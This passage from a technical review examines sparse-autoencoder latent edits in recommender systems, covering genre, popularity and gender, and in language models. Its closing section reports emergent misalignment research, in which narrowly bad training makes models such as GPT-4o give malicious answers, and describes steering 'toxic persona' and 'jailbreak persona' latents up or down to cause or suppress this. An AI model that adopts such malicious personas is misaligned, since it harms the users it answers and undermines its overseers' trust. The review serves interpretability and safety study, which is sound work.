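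The label failed outright in one case, BERT4Rec's best latent for Westerns, which had a correlation of only 0.16 with the genre. Raising this latent greatly increased the share of War films and barely affected Westerns. The selection procedure always returns a best latent, even if none fits, and Westerns make up just 1.5% of the data. In GPTRec, where the correlation was 0.44, the Western latent worked as labelled. A weak correlation is therefore a warning sign, but five latents per model are too few to set a threshold. BERT4Rec's Action latent had a correlation of 0.29 and still moved its genre as expected.

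A stronger correlation with a genre did not guarantee better control of recommendations. Klenitskiy and colleagues compared the SAE with linear probes trained on the same activations to predict genres. Each probe gives a direction for its genre. The probes' correlation with the genres averaged 0.7, against 0.44 for the best latents. The researchers then scaled the probe and latent directions to be comparable and added multiples of each to the layer's original output. The effects were very similar for Sci-Fi, Action and Fantasy, but the probe worked better for Children and the latent for Western.

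It is impressive that an SAE trained without genre labels matched a method built from them, but choosing the Sci-Fi latent out of 2,048 also required the labels. A service that has genre labels and only wants to control genres gains little from an SAE. The case for SAEs is stronger for concepts that nobody had labelled, such as Japanese anime, which one latent responds to while mostly ignoring other animation, but the sweep covered only genres.

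### Edits to users, items and histories

An edit to the first layer of a transformer passes through all the later layers before it reaches the scores. Other researchers have edited latents nearer the output or in the input. Wang and colleagues edited the user's vector immediately before the recommender compares it with the items. So little computation remains at that point that the change in each score can be calculated exactly. *From Knots to Knobs* (Spišák, Peška and colleagues, 2026) uses collaborative-filtering autoencoders, which compress a user's whole history into one vector and then expand that vector into a score for every item, and places an SAE between the two steps. *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* uses "two-tower" models, which compute one vector for the user and another for the item, and its main example edits the item's vector. Luo,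 Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Vocabulary Is Already Here*, edited the description of past purchases that a recommender reads.

| Study | Site of the edit | Edit | Measure of success | Accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Output of the first layer | Clamp to −10 … 10 | Genre's share of the top ten | nDCG mostly down by less than 10% for doses below 2 in size |
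| Wang and colleagues | User's vector before scoring | Multiply the value by −10 … 10 | How often the concept appears in the top ten | Not reported |
| *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts* | Item's vector, in the main example | Raise the value | Item's rank in users' top 30 | Not reported |
| Spišák and colleagues | User's vector inside an autoencoder | Blend in one latent | Share of items with the chosen tag | Relevance to hidden items, which depended on model and dose |
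| Luo and colleagues | Items in the user's history | Shift existing values slightly | Share of the top ten with the latent in their identifiers | At least 98% of Recall@10 kept on validation data |

Wang and colleagues trained SAEs on three types of recommender: general (matrix factorisation), graph-based and sequential. Their table of average editing effects covers only the sequential recommender SASRec. For each latent, they took the cases in which it was active, multiplied its value by −10 or 10, and measured how often its concept and those of other latents appeared in the recommendations.

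| Dataset | Concept counted | Unedited | Value × −10 | Value × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon groceries | Edited latent's | 30.1% | 9.3% | 43.2% |
| Amazon groceries | Other latents' | 7.2% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
| MovieLens | Edited latent's | 35.7% | 3.8% | 47.5% |
| MovieLens | Other latents' | 2.9% | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| LastFM (music) | Edited latent's | 23.3% | 11.2% | 32.3% |
| LastFM (music) | Other latents' | 4.0% | 4.3% | 4.0% |

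On all three datasets, positive edits made the intended concept appear more often in recommendations and negative edits made it appear less often. The negative edits worked better. On MovieLens, they removed 89% of the concept's appearances, while the positive edits increased them by only a third. Wang and colleagues suggest that the edited latent may fail to dominate because seven others are active alongside it, especially if its value was initially low.

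The paper also stresses that the other concepts moved by no more than half a percentage point. But those concepts were rare, so even a change that small can be large in relative terms. A fall from 2.9% to 2.4% is a loss of about one sixth. An average over many concepts can also hide rises and falls that cancel out. Even so, the edited concept changed far more than the others in relative terms, so the edits were selective on the whole.

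Unlike clamping, multiplication cannot introduce a concept to someone new, because it does nothing for users in whom the latent is at zero. It changes the latent most in users in whom it is already strong. The averages also don't test plain ablation, which sets the latent to zero, because multiplying by −10 moves it far past zero. The labels had an advantage in predicting recommendations because Wang and colleagues wrote them from the items that the model recommended while the latent was active, so each label already reflected the model's output as well as the user's history.

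*Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) measured selectivity by comparing whole recommendation lists before and after an edit. Editing latents related to gender changed the recommendations systematically, but the edited lists overlapped heavily with the originals, and items moved only slightly on average. A weak edit would also produce heavy overlap, so the overlap is desirable only if the intended change is large enough to be useful.

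Editing an item has different consequences from editing a user. The main example in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* raises a genre-aligned latent in Bob Dylan's vector in a music recommender, without retraining the base model. Dylan entered the top 30 for listeners who preferred metal, contemporary pop or electronic music, and rose further as the latent's value increased. Other examples steer users under 18 towards children's films and suppress horror for sensitive users.

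These edits behave as the labels predict, but the measure of success is weak. The listeners had shown no liking for Dylan, so a higher rank proves that the edit changed the scores, but not that anyone would want the recommendation. The paper calls its interventions preliminary.

### Where the same method fails

Spišák and colleagues trained 288 SAEs. They used two datasets, two kinds of autoencoder in three sizes each, and 24 SAE settings for every combination. Their work is the best evidence that success in one recommender does not necessarily carry over to another.

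Their edit promotes a concept. They first rescale the user's latent values to sum to one, giving $\bar{z}$, and then blend in the chosen latent $j$:

$$\tilde{z} = (1 - \alpha)\,\bar{z} + \alpha\, \mathbf{1}_j$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_j$ is a vector with a one for latent $j$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the dose. Raising one latent therefore multiplies all the others by $1 - \alpha$. For a user who liked classic Hollywood films, musicals and film noir, a dose of 0.15 on the "Children" latent added *Toy Story*, and the same dose on the "David Lynch" latent added *Mulholland Drive*. The "love story" latent added *Titanic*, but also *Casablanca* and *The Sound of Music*, which suited the user's existing taste.

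Spišák and colleagues labelled latents with the tags that people had attached to films, and they tried two ways of matching a tag to a latent. One picks the latent whose activity is most unique to the tag, and the other picks the latent that best represents the tag, even if it also represents other tags. In ELSA, a linear autoencoder, both kinds of latent shifted recommendations towards the tag at a dose of 0.1. However, the unique latent was so specific that it could promote only a fraction of the tagged films, and using it reduced relevance more for the same gain.

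By contrast, boosting the representative latents failed completely in MultVAE, a deeper, probabilistic autoencoder, because the same few latents best represented many different tags. Boosting the unique latents worked somewhat better, but still less well than in ELSA, even though MultVAE's latents were, by one measure, the most selective in their responses to tags. The rescaling step may have contributed, since it changes the length of the reconstructed vector and MultVAE is sensitive to more than the vector's angle.

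Overlapping labels cause trouble in ELSA as well. One latent is the most specific match for "Ralph Fiennes", "Anthony Hopkins", "Edward Norton", "FBI" and "Hannibal Lecter". "Hannibal Lecter" is clearly the best label, so an editor who boosted the latent to promote films about the FBI would presumably get films about Hannibal Lecter instead. Another latent is the top match for "space action", "space adventure" and "classic sci-fi", probably because the first *Star Wars* film has all three tags and is the most frequently tagged film in the data.

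Spišák and colleagues tested only promotion and describe suppression as a trivial extension. Suppression may be trivial to program, but the example of the science-fiction user above gives a reason to doubt that it would work as well. Promoting a concept takes one strong latent, whereas removing it requires dealing with every source of it.

### What the edits cost in accuracy

Some of the loss in nDCG occurs before anyone edits a latent, when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. In GPTRec, this replacement lowered nDCG by only 2%. In Wang and colleagues' tests the loss varied a good deal, although they describe their recommenders' performance as largely stable under reconstruction. nDCG over the top ten fell by 0–7% on MovieLens, depending on the recommender, and by 21–24% on LastFM in all four recommenders tested. Adding the reconstruction error back after the edit would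 avoid most of this loss.

Spišák and colleagues found that the loss depended on the number of active latents and on how the recommender uses the vector. A version of ELSA with 1,024-dimensional vectors kept 87% of its nDCG over the top 20 with 8 active latents, and 94% with 32. ELSA scores an unseen item by the dot product of the user's vector and the item's, so the length of the user's vector doesn't affect the ranking. Training the SAE to match only the vector's angle raised the 32-latent figure to 97%. The same change made MultVAE perform much worse, because MultVAE also needs the reconstruction to be close to the original vector in distance.

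*Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems* tackles the problem in training. A reconstruction can be close to the original vector and still reorder the items, so the paper adds a term that compares predicted scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rec}} = \alpha\,\|e - \tilde{e}\|^2 + \beta\,\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{(u,i)\in S}\big(\hat{y}_{u,i} - \tilde{y}_{u,i}\big)^2$$

In this formula, $e$ is a user's or item's vector, $\tilde{e}$ is its reconstruction, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. $S$ is a random sample of user–item pairs, $\hat{y}_{u,i}$ is the recommender's original score for a pair, and $\tilde{y}_{u,i}$ is the score computed from the reconstructed vectors. The recommender stays frozen. Without the second term, the reconstructed top-30 lists matched the originals poorly. Increasing $\beta$ improved the match, but with diminishing returns, and a large $\beta$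 made the latents less sparse. The latents were most coherent at intermediate values of $\beta$. An operator may therefore have to give up some fidelity to the original recommender to get latents that are easier to label.

The edit itself also makes the recommendations worse. Across their sweep, Klenitskiy and colleagues measured nDCG, coverage (the share of the catalogue that appears in recommendations) and the average difference between users' lists, which would shrink if everyone received the same popular science-fiction films. For doses smaller than 2 in either direction, nDCG and coverage fell by less than 10% in most cases, and the lists stayed about as different as before. Beyond 5, the losses could be large. Suppression was no safer than promotion, because pushing one genre far down greatly increased the share of dissimilar genres. The dose of −2 that cleared one user's list of science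 fiction is therefore at the edge of the safe range.

Part of that loss follows from removing science fiction as intended. nDCG measures how well the recommender predicts what people watched, and science fiction accounts for 18% of the films watched in the data. A list without science fiction will miss the next film whenever it belongs to that genre, even if the edit works as intended. Measuring nDCG separately for users whose next film came from another genre would isolate the unintended loss. The experiments do not include live tests, which would be needed to find out whether people who asked for less science fiction are happier with the edited lists.

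By contrast, the relevance test of Spišák and colleagues favours the edit. They hid a fifth of each user's interactions, found the tag that stood out most among the hidden items compared with the visible ones, and boosted that tag's latent. The edit therefore steered each user towards something the user was known to have chosen. This reasonably imitates a person who asks for what they want, but it understates the loss of relevance when an operator applies one edit to everybody.

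Luo and colleagues set a limit on the loss of accuracy in advance, then measured how much they could control recommendations within it. They ran an existing SAE for the language model GPT-2 on Amazon product descriptions. Each product's identifier is a short list of its most distinctive latents, and a separate recommender learns to predict the next product's identifier from a user's history. The researchers slightly raised or lowered one latent wherever it was already active in that history, and left the identifiers of the candidate products unchanged. They considered only changes that kept at least 98% of the original Recall@10, the share of users whose next purchase appears in the top ten, on validation data.

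Their comparison is also the most carefully controlled of the group. For every latent they edited, they chose three control latents that were active about as often and as strongly in users' histories, and they scaled the control edits to the same size. One latent in the sports catalogue is labelled as relating to ammunition and weapons. Each product is identified by four latents, and 77 of the 78 training products whose identifiers include this one have titles that fit hunting or shooting. Across 332 users, raising this latent increased the share of top-ten identifiers that include it by 1.37 percentage points more than the control edits did (95% interval 0.65 to 2.19).

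This effect is real but small, about one extra product in every seven lists. Luo and colleagues made 36 such comparisons without correcting for their number, so one or two could appear significant by chance, but this effect is far enough from zero that it would probably survive a correction. In their tests, the response varied with both the latent and the dose, so an operator who wants to keep nearly all of the recommender's accuracy would have to calibrate each latent separately and may find that some barely change the list.

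## Can latent edits control a property spread over many latents, such as popularity?

Popularity bias is a recommender's tendency to over-recommend popular items. On Douban, a Chinese review site, the most popular 20% of items account for 86.3% of users' interactions. Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, trained a standard matrix-factorisation recommender on these data. The same 20% of items filled more than 99.7% of the recommended places, and 0.6% of items filled more than 63%.

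*A Survey on Popularity Bias in Recommender Systems* (2023) found no single definition of popularity bias. *Aligning Recommendations with User Popularity Preferences* (Schirmer, Martynec and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three meanings. The recommended items may be very popular on average, a few items may make up most of the recommendations, or a user's recommendations may be more or less popular than the items that user normally chooses. An edit can improve one of these and worsen another.

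### Why popularity is harder to isolate than a genre

An SAE can devote a latent to a tag such as "Western", which a film either has or doesn't. Popularity, by contrast, is a count of everyone's choices and correlates with many other traits. In the master's thesis *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov gives the example of a latent for action films, which would also respond to popular films because action films tend to be popular. SAE training rewards only sparse, accurate reconstruction, so popularity might not get its own latent.

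Popularity may still be a single direction in the recommender itself. Lin and colleagues arranged a recommender's scores in a matrix with a row for each user and a column for each item, then split the matrix into patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. The strongest pattern matched the items' popularity almost exactly, with a cosine similarity above 0.98 in three recommenders on three datasets. Recommenders with short vectors can represent only a few patterns, and the strongest is learned first during training, so these recommenders give popularity more weight than it has in the data.

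One direction in the model can correspond to many SAE latents. If the latents for action films, recent films and famous franchises each have a decoder direction that points partly along the popularity direction, ablating one of these latents removes only its contribution along that direction.

Popularity is also tied to accuracy. When most choices fall on a few items, a recommender that has no information about a user does fairly well by suggesting those items, and offline evaluation scores it on the same skewed choices. Reducing the influence of popularity can hurt predictions for almost everyone, while removing science fiction mainly hurts them for users whose next film is science fiction.

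### How PopSteer selects and shifts latents

*From Insight to Intervention* (Ahmadov and Mansoury, 2026) presents PopSteer, a method that edits many latents at once. Its main tests use SASRec, which scores each item by the dot product of the item's vector and a 64-number user vector. A TopK SAE with at least 2,048 latents, of which 36 to 56 can be active at once, reconstructs the user vector. Reconstruction alone reduced accuracy only slightly, with nDCG falling from 0.1204 to 0.1202 on MovieLens-1M (films) and from 0.0202 to 0.0197 on Yelp (restaurants).

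To find the latents tied to popularity, Ahmadov and Mansoury created synthetic users. Half have histories of 50 items drawn at random from the most popular 10% of the catalogue, and the other half have histories drawn from the least popular 10%. The random draws are meant to ensure that the items in a history share only their popularity. An earlier version replaced the items in real users' histories but kept each history's length. Ahmadov found that it worked less well because many histories were too short to give a clear signal.

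They then ran both groups through the recommender and the SAE, and compared each latent's values using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two means in units of the typical spread:

$$d_j = \frac{\mu_{j,\text{pop}} - \mu_{j,\text{unpop}}}{\sqrt{(\sigma_{j,\text{pop}}^2 + \sigma_{j,\text{unpop}}^2)/2}}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of latent $j$ in each group. The latent responds more to popular items when $d_j$ is positive and more to unpopular items when it is negative.

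For real users, PopSteer lowers the latents whose $d_j$ is above a threshold $\beta$ and raises those whose $d_j$ is below $-\beta$:

$$z'_j = \begin{cases} z_j - \alpha_{\text{pop}}\,\dfrac{|d_j|}{\max_i |d_i|}\,\sigma_j & \text{if } d_j > \beta \\[2ex] z_j + \alpha_{\text{unpop}}\,\dfrac{|d_j|}{\max_i |d_i|}\,\sigma_j & \text{if } d_j < -\beta \end{cases}$$

Here $\sigma_j$ is the latent's standard deviation among real users, and the two $\alpha$ values set the size of the shift. Because $z_j$ is the encoder's output before the TopK step, the shift can also change which latents are active.

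Suppose a latent averages 1.5 for the popular-only users, with a standard deviation of 0.7, and 0.5 for the unpopular-only users, with a standard deviation of 0.1. The denominator of $d_j$ is $\sqrt{(0.49 + 0.01)/2} = 0.5$, so $d_j = 1.0/0.5 = 2$. If the largest $|d|$ of any latent is 5 and $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$ is 3, PopSteer shifts the latent by $3 \times 2/5 = 1.2$ standard deviations. If the latent's standard deviation among real users is 0.5, PopSteer subtracts $1.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$ from its value for each of them.

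A user with a value of 1.5 now has 0.9, and a user with 0.8 now has 0.2. Suppose a latent needs at least 0.4 to be among the top K. The latent then stays active for the first user, but for the second it drops to zero, so the shift becomes an ablation and another latent takes its place. Ahmadov shows that a latent's contribution to the change in an item's score is the change in the latent's value times the dot product of its decoder direction with the item's vector. If that product is 0.3 for a blockbuster, the change in this latent lowers the film's score by 0.18 for the first user and by 0.24 for the second.

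Ahmadov and Mansoury shift activations because they expect zeroing or clamping to distort the distribution of activations and cause side effects. They measure each shift in standard deviations, so it is proportional to the latent's normal variation, and they weight it so that it stays small for latents only loosely tied to popularity. They also cite earlier work on neural networks in which edits of this kind did less harm than zeroing.

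The argument is reasonable, but their controls do not include zeroing, so we cannot tell how much shifting helps by comparison. The shifts can also be large, since an $\alpha$ of 3 moves the most biased latent by three standard deviations. In a conference paper that shares the thesis's title, *Opening the Black Box*, Ahmadov and Mansoury (2025) switched latents off completely. Recommendations became less concentrated on a few items when they switched off popularity latents, and more concentrated when they switched off the opposite ones. Both effects are in the predicted direction, though full ablation may reduce accuracy more than shifting does.

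### Results and controls

Ahmadov and Mansoury measured concentration in two ways. Item coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least five users' top-ten lists. The Gini index measures how unevenly the places are divided among items. If $n$ items appear $c_1 \le c_2 \le \dots \le c_n$ times, it is

$$G = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{n} (2j - n - 1)\, c_j}{n \sum_{j=1}^{n} c_j}$$

If four items appear twice each, the index is 0. If they appear 1, 1, 2 and 4 times, it is 0.31, and if one item takes all eight places, it is 0.75, the maximum for four items. A recommender that chose items at random would score almost perfectly on both measures, so they are informative only alongside nDCG.

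The 2026 paper has two controls. The noise control adds random noise to the latents that PopSteer selects. The random-choice control applies shifts of the same size and sign as PopSteer's to an equal number of randomly chosen latents. The researchers tuned PopSteer and the noise so that nDCG would fall by no more than 10%.

| Dataset | Threshold $\beta$ | Coverage: PopSteer / noise / random | Gini: PopSteer / noise / random |
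|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 1.0 | 0.565 / 0.474 / 0.479 | 0.670 / 0.744 / 0.744 |
| MovieLens-1M | 1.5 | 0.553 / 0.475 / 0.475 | 0.675 / 0.743 / 0.743 |
| BeerAdvocate | 1.0 | 0.294 / 0.213 / 0.241 | 0.791 / 0.868 / 0.844 |
| BeerAdvocate | 1.5 | 0.285 / 0.234 / 0.232 | 0.799 / 0.843 / 0.852 |
| Yelp | 1.0 | 0.359 / 0.337 / 0.340 | 0.814 / 0.827 / 0.827 |
| Yelp | 1.5 | 0.341 / 0.338 / 0.345 | 0.825 / 0.826 / 0.823 |

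On MovieLens-1M at a threshold of 1.0, PopSteer recommended about 300 more of the 3,417 films than either control did. The gains were also clear on BeerAdvocate, a beer-review site. On Yelp they were small, and at a threshold of 1.5 random choice did slightly better than PopSteer on both measures. The difference was about 70 of 16,253 restaurants and may be due to chance, but it contradicts the paper's statement that PopSteer was consistently superior on all datasets.

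The random-choice control is also rather weak, because it matches the number of latents and the size of the shifts but not how often the latents are active. The paper doesn't report nDCG for the individual results, so PopSteer may have used more of the permitted 10% loss than the controls did.

The 2025 paper includes a fairer comparison with noise. When Ahmadov and Mansoury edited all 4,096 latents on MovieLens-1M, nDCG was nearly the same for PopSteer (0.1106) and noise (0.1110), but PopSteer lowered the Gini index from 0.749 to 0.668, while noise lowered it only to 0.739. When they edited just the 1,024 most biased latents, noise lowered the Gini index more than PopSteer did but also reduced accuracy more. The direction of the shifts matters on this dataset, but PopSteer's advantage over noise appeared only when the edit was broad.

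PopSteer also did well against methods that reorder a model's output without changing the model. On MovieLens-1M and BeerAdvocate, it reduced concentration more than five such methods did, at similar nDCG. On Yelp, two of them reduced concentration more than PopSteer but lost more accuracy. Ahmadov's results were weaker with LightGCN, a recommender that ignores the order of a user's history, and several of the reordering methods beat PopSteer on Yelp and BeerAdvocate. The LightGCN test also selected latents using real users instead of synthetic ones, so either the recommender or the selection method could explain the weaker results.

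### One popularity latent or many

How widely popularity is spread over latents depends on the dataset. Ahmadov lowered the most biased latents by one standard deviation each, gradually increasing the number lowered. On MovieLens-1M, lowering one latent made recommendations much less concentrated, while lowering a different one made them much more concentrated. BeerAdvocate also had one dominant popularity latent. No latent stood out on Yelp or Steam, a dataset of video games, and lowering up to 100 latents on Yelp changed the Gini index by only about 0.01.

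This may explain why the edit failed at the strict threshold on Yelp. If many latents each carry a little of the popularity signal, a threshold of 1.5 excludes most of them, and the edit leaves much of the signal unchanged. The synthetic users also suit Yelp less well. In a two-dimensional map of latent values, real MovieLens-1M and BeerAdvocate users lay nearer the popular-only synthetic users, but real Yelp users lay nearer the unpopular-only ones even before the edit.

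PopSteer can therefore control a distributed property to some extent, because it doesn't need one latent to represent all of it. The drawback is that its labels are less specific. A latent with a high $d_j$ may represent action films, in which case lowering it reduces action films along with popularity. Ahmadov and Mansoury measured concentration and accuracy but not the mix of genres, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

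### Why suppression costs accuracy sooner

Ahmadov and Mansoury found that accuracy fell earlier and more steeply when they increased $\alpha_{\text{pop}}$, which suppresses popularity latents, than when they increased $\alpha_{\text{unpop}}$, which boosts the others. They attribute this to the model's reliance on popular items. Lin and colleagues found that popularity was the largest component of the scores in the recommenders they studied, which may explain why the reliance is so strong. Suppressing the popularity latents removes information that predicts many users' next choices, as well as any tastes those latents also represent.

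Boosting leaves that information in place. It may also reduce accuracy less partly because it changes the recommendations less. Ahmadov notes that latents for unpopular items tend to have weak signals, because the training data contain few examples to learn them from. On Steam, where popularity is extremely skewed, boosting these latents did not improve the Gini index. An operator who sees little loss of accuracy from boosting should therefore check that the recommendations have changed.

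Ahmadov and Mansoury computed nDCG separately for popular and unpopular items. PopSteer improved it for the unpopular items and lowered it somewhat for the popular ones, so at least some of the newly promoted items were ones that users went on to choose.

### Less popular is not always better matched

Schirmer and colleagues tested PopSteer on a separate question, whether users want less popular recommendations. Their error measure compares the popularity distribution of a user's recommendations with that of the items in the user's history, and is zero when the two match at every point checked. On four datasets, PopSteer made the match worse and moderately lowered nDCG.

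Reducing popularity for everyone moved the lists further from users' tastes, mainly because the unedited SASRec already recommended items slightly less popular than those users usually chose on three of the four datasets. This is consistent with the improvements in coverage and the Gini index, which don't account for each user's preferences.

Schirmer and colleagues proposed an alternative that does not use an SAE. They computed a single direction in activation space by taking the difference between SASRec's average activations for synthetic popular and unpopular histories. For each user, they estimated whether the recommendations were too popular or not popular enough, then moved the activation along this direction to compensate. The error fell by 4–16% across the four datasets, and nDCG fell by at most 10%. When they instead moved every user's activation by the same amount, the error more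 than doubled on two datasets.

PopSteer's formula moves a given latent by the same amount for every user, and a uniform shift without an SAE did the same damage. The uniform shift is therefore more likely than the SAE to have caused PopSteer's poor match. The uniform version of the single direction still lowered the average popularity of recommendations on all four datasets, so controlling popularity does not require an SAE. The SAE's advantage is that it can reveal which latents carry popularity, as it did on MovieLens-1M.

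### Latents with an unlabelled link to gender

Ahmadov and Mansoury suggest applying their procedure to gender bias, using purpose-built synthetic data. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* instead found gender-linked latents by reading labels. Its recommender learned a 20-number vector for each user and product from Amazon Fashion ratings. Its Matryoshka SAE has 50 latents and is trained to reconstruct each vector from the first 5 latents alone, then from the first 10, and so on, so early latents tend to learn broad concepts. Neither model was trained on product categories.

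Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 labelled each latent from the names and categories of its 25 most strongly activating products. The researchers chose six latents associated with women's clothing, lingerie and footwear, multiplied their values by 0.5 to suppress them or by 1.5 to amplify them, and compared the top 50 recommendations for 50 users. Women's products made up 53% of the unedited recommendations, 52% after suppression and 54% after amplification. The edited lists shared 97% of their items with the originals.

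Both changes are in the expected direction but tiny. An overlap of 97% means the edit replaced about 1.5 products per list, and a change of one percentage point is a net difference of half a product. Multiplying the latents by factors from 2 to 16 gradually raised the share of women's products, which is better evidence than two small changes. However, the only control was the unedited model, so the study cannot show that these six latents affect that share more than any other six would. The SAE was also trained only on product vectors, while the paper describes the edit as a change to user representations, where the labels may be less reliable.

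The changes in product categories were more specific than the label "women's" implies. Suppressing the latents made bras, lingerie and flat shoes rarer, and jeans and athletic wear more common. The latents seem to represent particular kinds of product sold in women's departments, and halving the latents' values left most of the women's share intact.

These associations came from patterns in what people bought, so leaving gender out of the training data does not prevent the model from learning them. Someone who edits a latent labelled "flat shoes" for commercial reasons could unintentionally change the balance between women's and men's products. Someone who suppresses a few latents with gendered labels could wrongly assume that the model no longer uses gender. The study classified products, not shoppers, so it does not show whether the edits affected women and men differently.

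*Fair on the Surface?* (2026) compared groups of users in recommenders built on language models. It computed the difference between the average female and male activations and removed that direction while the models ran. The gender difference inside the models shrank, but the recommendations for the two groups became more different. An operator who edits gender-linked latents therefore needs to compare the recommendations each group receives.

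## Does ablating a latent in a language model remove the behaviour it names?

Recommender latents mostly stand for kinds of item, so an experimenter can check an edit by counting how many items of that kind the model recommends. A language model's latents can stand for a cue in a text, a behaviour or a field of knowledge, and each needs its own test. Some experimenters set these latents to zero, others make them negative, and many only raise them. Raising a latent can show that it is sufficient for a behaviour, but not that it is necessary.

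### An unwanted cue in a classifier

Zero ablation had one of its clearest successes in a test about gender in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a classifier on the activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M, to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could get every example right from gender alone. The researchers then tested it on equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

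Their method, SHIFT, starts by finding the latents that affect the classifier. The effect of ablating a latent is the classifier's loss with the latent at zero minus its loss without the edit. Measuring this directly would take a separate run for every latent, so they estimated it from gradients. The simplest estimate is

$$\text{effect of ablating latent } i \;\approx\; -z_i\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z_i}$$

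where $z_i$ is the latent's activation value and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss. If a latent has the value 2 and each unit of it lowers the loss by 0.3, ablating it should raise the loss by about 0.6. This assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the latent falls to zero. Marks and colleagues therefore used a more accurate version, which combines gradients from ten points along the way.

For each of the 67 latents with a large enough effect, the researchers read the texts that activated it most strongly and looked at which words became more or less probable when they ablated it. They judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession, including some that promote female-associated language in biographies of women, and set all 55 to zero. They made these judgements without seeing any biographies of male nurses or female professors.

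| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Agreement with gender | Accuracy on male nurses and female professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.5% |
| 55 latents ablated by human judgement | 88.5% | 54.0% | 84.5% |
| Same edit, then retrained on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 91.1% |
| 55 latents chosen using the balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 84.2% |
| 55 neurons chosen using the balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 52.3% |
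| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 93.6% |

The last column, calculated from the other two on the basis that the four groups are equally large, shows the effect most clearly. The unedited classifier correctly classified only about a quarter of the people who didn't fit the pattern in its training data, while the edited one correctly classified 84.5% of them. General damage to the classifier can't explain this improvement, because random guessing would have been right only 50% of the time. The edit also lowered accuracy on male professors and female nurses from 99.3% to 92.5%.

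The researchers chose latents about as well by interpreting them as by using the balanced data, which showed directly which latents carried gender. They could not choose neurons by interpreting them, because they found almost none interpretable. Even when they ablated 55 neurons chosen with the balanced data, much of the dependence on gender remained.

The experiment shows that these latents, as a group, carried most of the gender cue. It doesn't show how much each latent mattered. The test covered only the classifier, so it also doesn't show how the edit would affect text written by the language model.

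Marks and colleagues also ablated latents in the language model itself, this time using mean ablation, in a test of subject-verb agreement. Ablating a few latents eliminated the model's preference for the correct verb form, even with the reconstruction error left in place, while the same result required ablating hundreds of neurons. However, the test measured only verb forms, and Hardy and Padó's results suggest that latents that affect grammar can also affect ordinary sentences.

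### A broad disposition

In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, makes it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for the latents that cause this in OpenAI's GPT-4o. They applied an SAE with 2.1 million latents to the original model and to versions trained on insecure code or bad advice. They listed the 1,000 latents whose activity on 44 test prompts rose most after this training.

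Next, they steered the original model with each latent by adding a multiple of its decoder direction at every token. They measured the dose relative to the typical length of an activation at that layer. They first used a dose of 0.4, then tried doses from 0.05 to 0.75 for the 40 most effective latents. For each of these, they kept the highest dose at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, and ten latents stood out.

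The strongest of these, which the researchers labelled "toxic persona", is active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Steering the original GPT-4o upwards with this latent made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering the badly trained models downwards suppressed their misalignment. The other nine latents also worked in both directions. The researchers had picked all ten for their effect when steering upwards, so the downward effect is the more independent result.

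The ten latents produce different kinds of bad behaviour. The toxic-persona latent made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate about facts, while a latent for sarcasm and satire caused factual errors. Lowering one latent may therefore leave other kinds of misalignment in place.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They selected 126 latents whose activity had changed under bad training and whose descriptions looked relevant. They steered with one latent at a time, at every token, and scored 240 answers to eight open questions. For each latent, they reported the steering strength that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

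Steering upwards with 25 of the 126 latents caused misalignment. In Gemma 3 27B, a latent for "harmful jailbreak persona" made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after bad training. The control was to steer three of the models with 50 latents each, chosen at random from those whose activity had also changed.

| Model | Average misalignment, selected latents | Average misalignment, random latents |
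|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 4.63% | 0.06% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.22% | 0.06% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.28% | 0.20% |

This is a good control, because the random latents had also responded to the training. It shows that not every edit of this kind makes a model malicious. The averages for the selected latents are low because most of them had little effect, so a relevant description was useful but far from sufficient. The control did not include Gemma 3, which gave the most striking result.

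Steering downwards also worked, but often with different latents. In Gemma 2, lowering a latent for "megalomaniacal declarations" reduced misalignment to about 1%, whether the model had been trained on bad medical, legal or security advice. However, the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Gemma 2 and Qwen did not consistently remove it when lowered, which is direct evidence that a latent's ability to produce a behaviour does not establish that lowering it will remove that behaviour. Vetter and colleagues suggest that suppression works best when the latent matches the mechanism driving that model's misalignment.

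Raising other latents, which bad training had made less active, also removed most of the misalignment. Raising Gemma 2's latent for "polite uncertainty markers" reduced misaligned answers after medical training from 27.5% (66 of 240) to 1.25% (3 of 240). Raising a Llama latent for claims about the assistant's role reduced them from 22.9% to 1.7%. An operator might be satisfied with either result, but neither shows that the model had stopped representing a malicious character. The random control covered only attempts to cause misalignment, so it is less certain that these reductions depended on the choice of latent.

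Neither study set a latent to zero. Subtracting a fixed amount at every token is a stronger edit than ablation, because it lowers the latent where it is active and also pushes it below zero where it is inactive. The nearest evidence on ablation is a study by Soligo and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues. Without using an SAE, Soligo and colleagues computed one direction from the difference between activations on aligned and misaligned answers, and found that removing it made many misaligned models more aligned.

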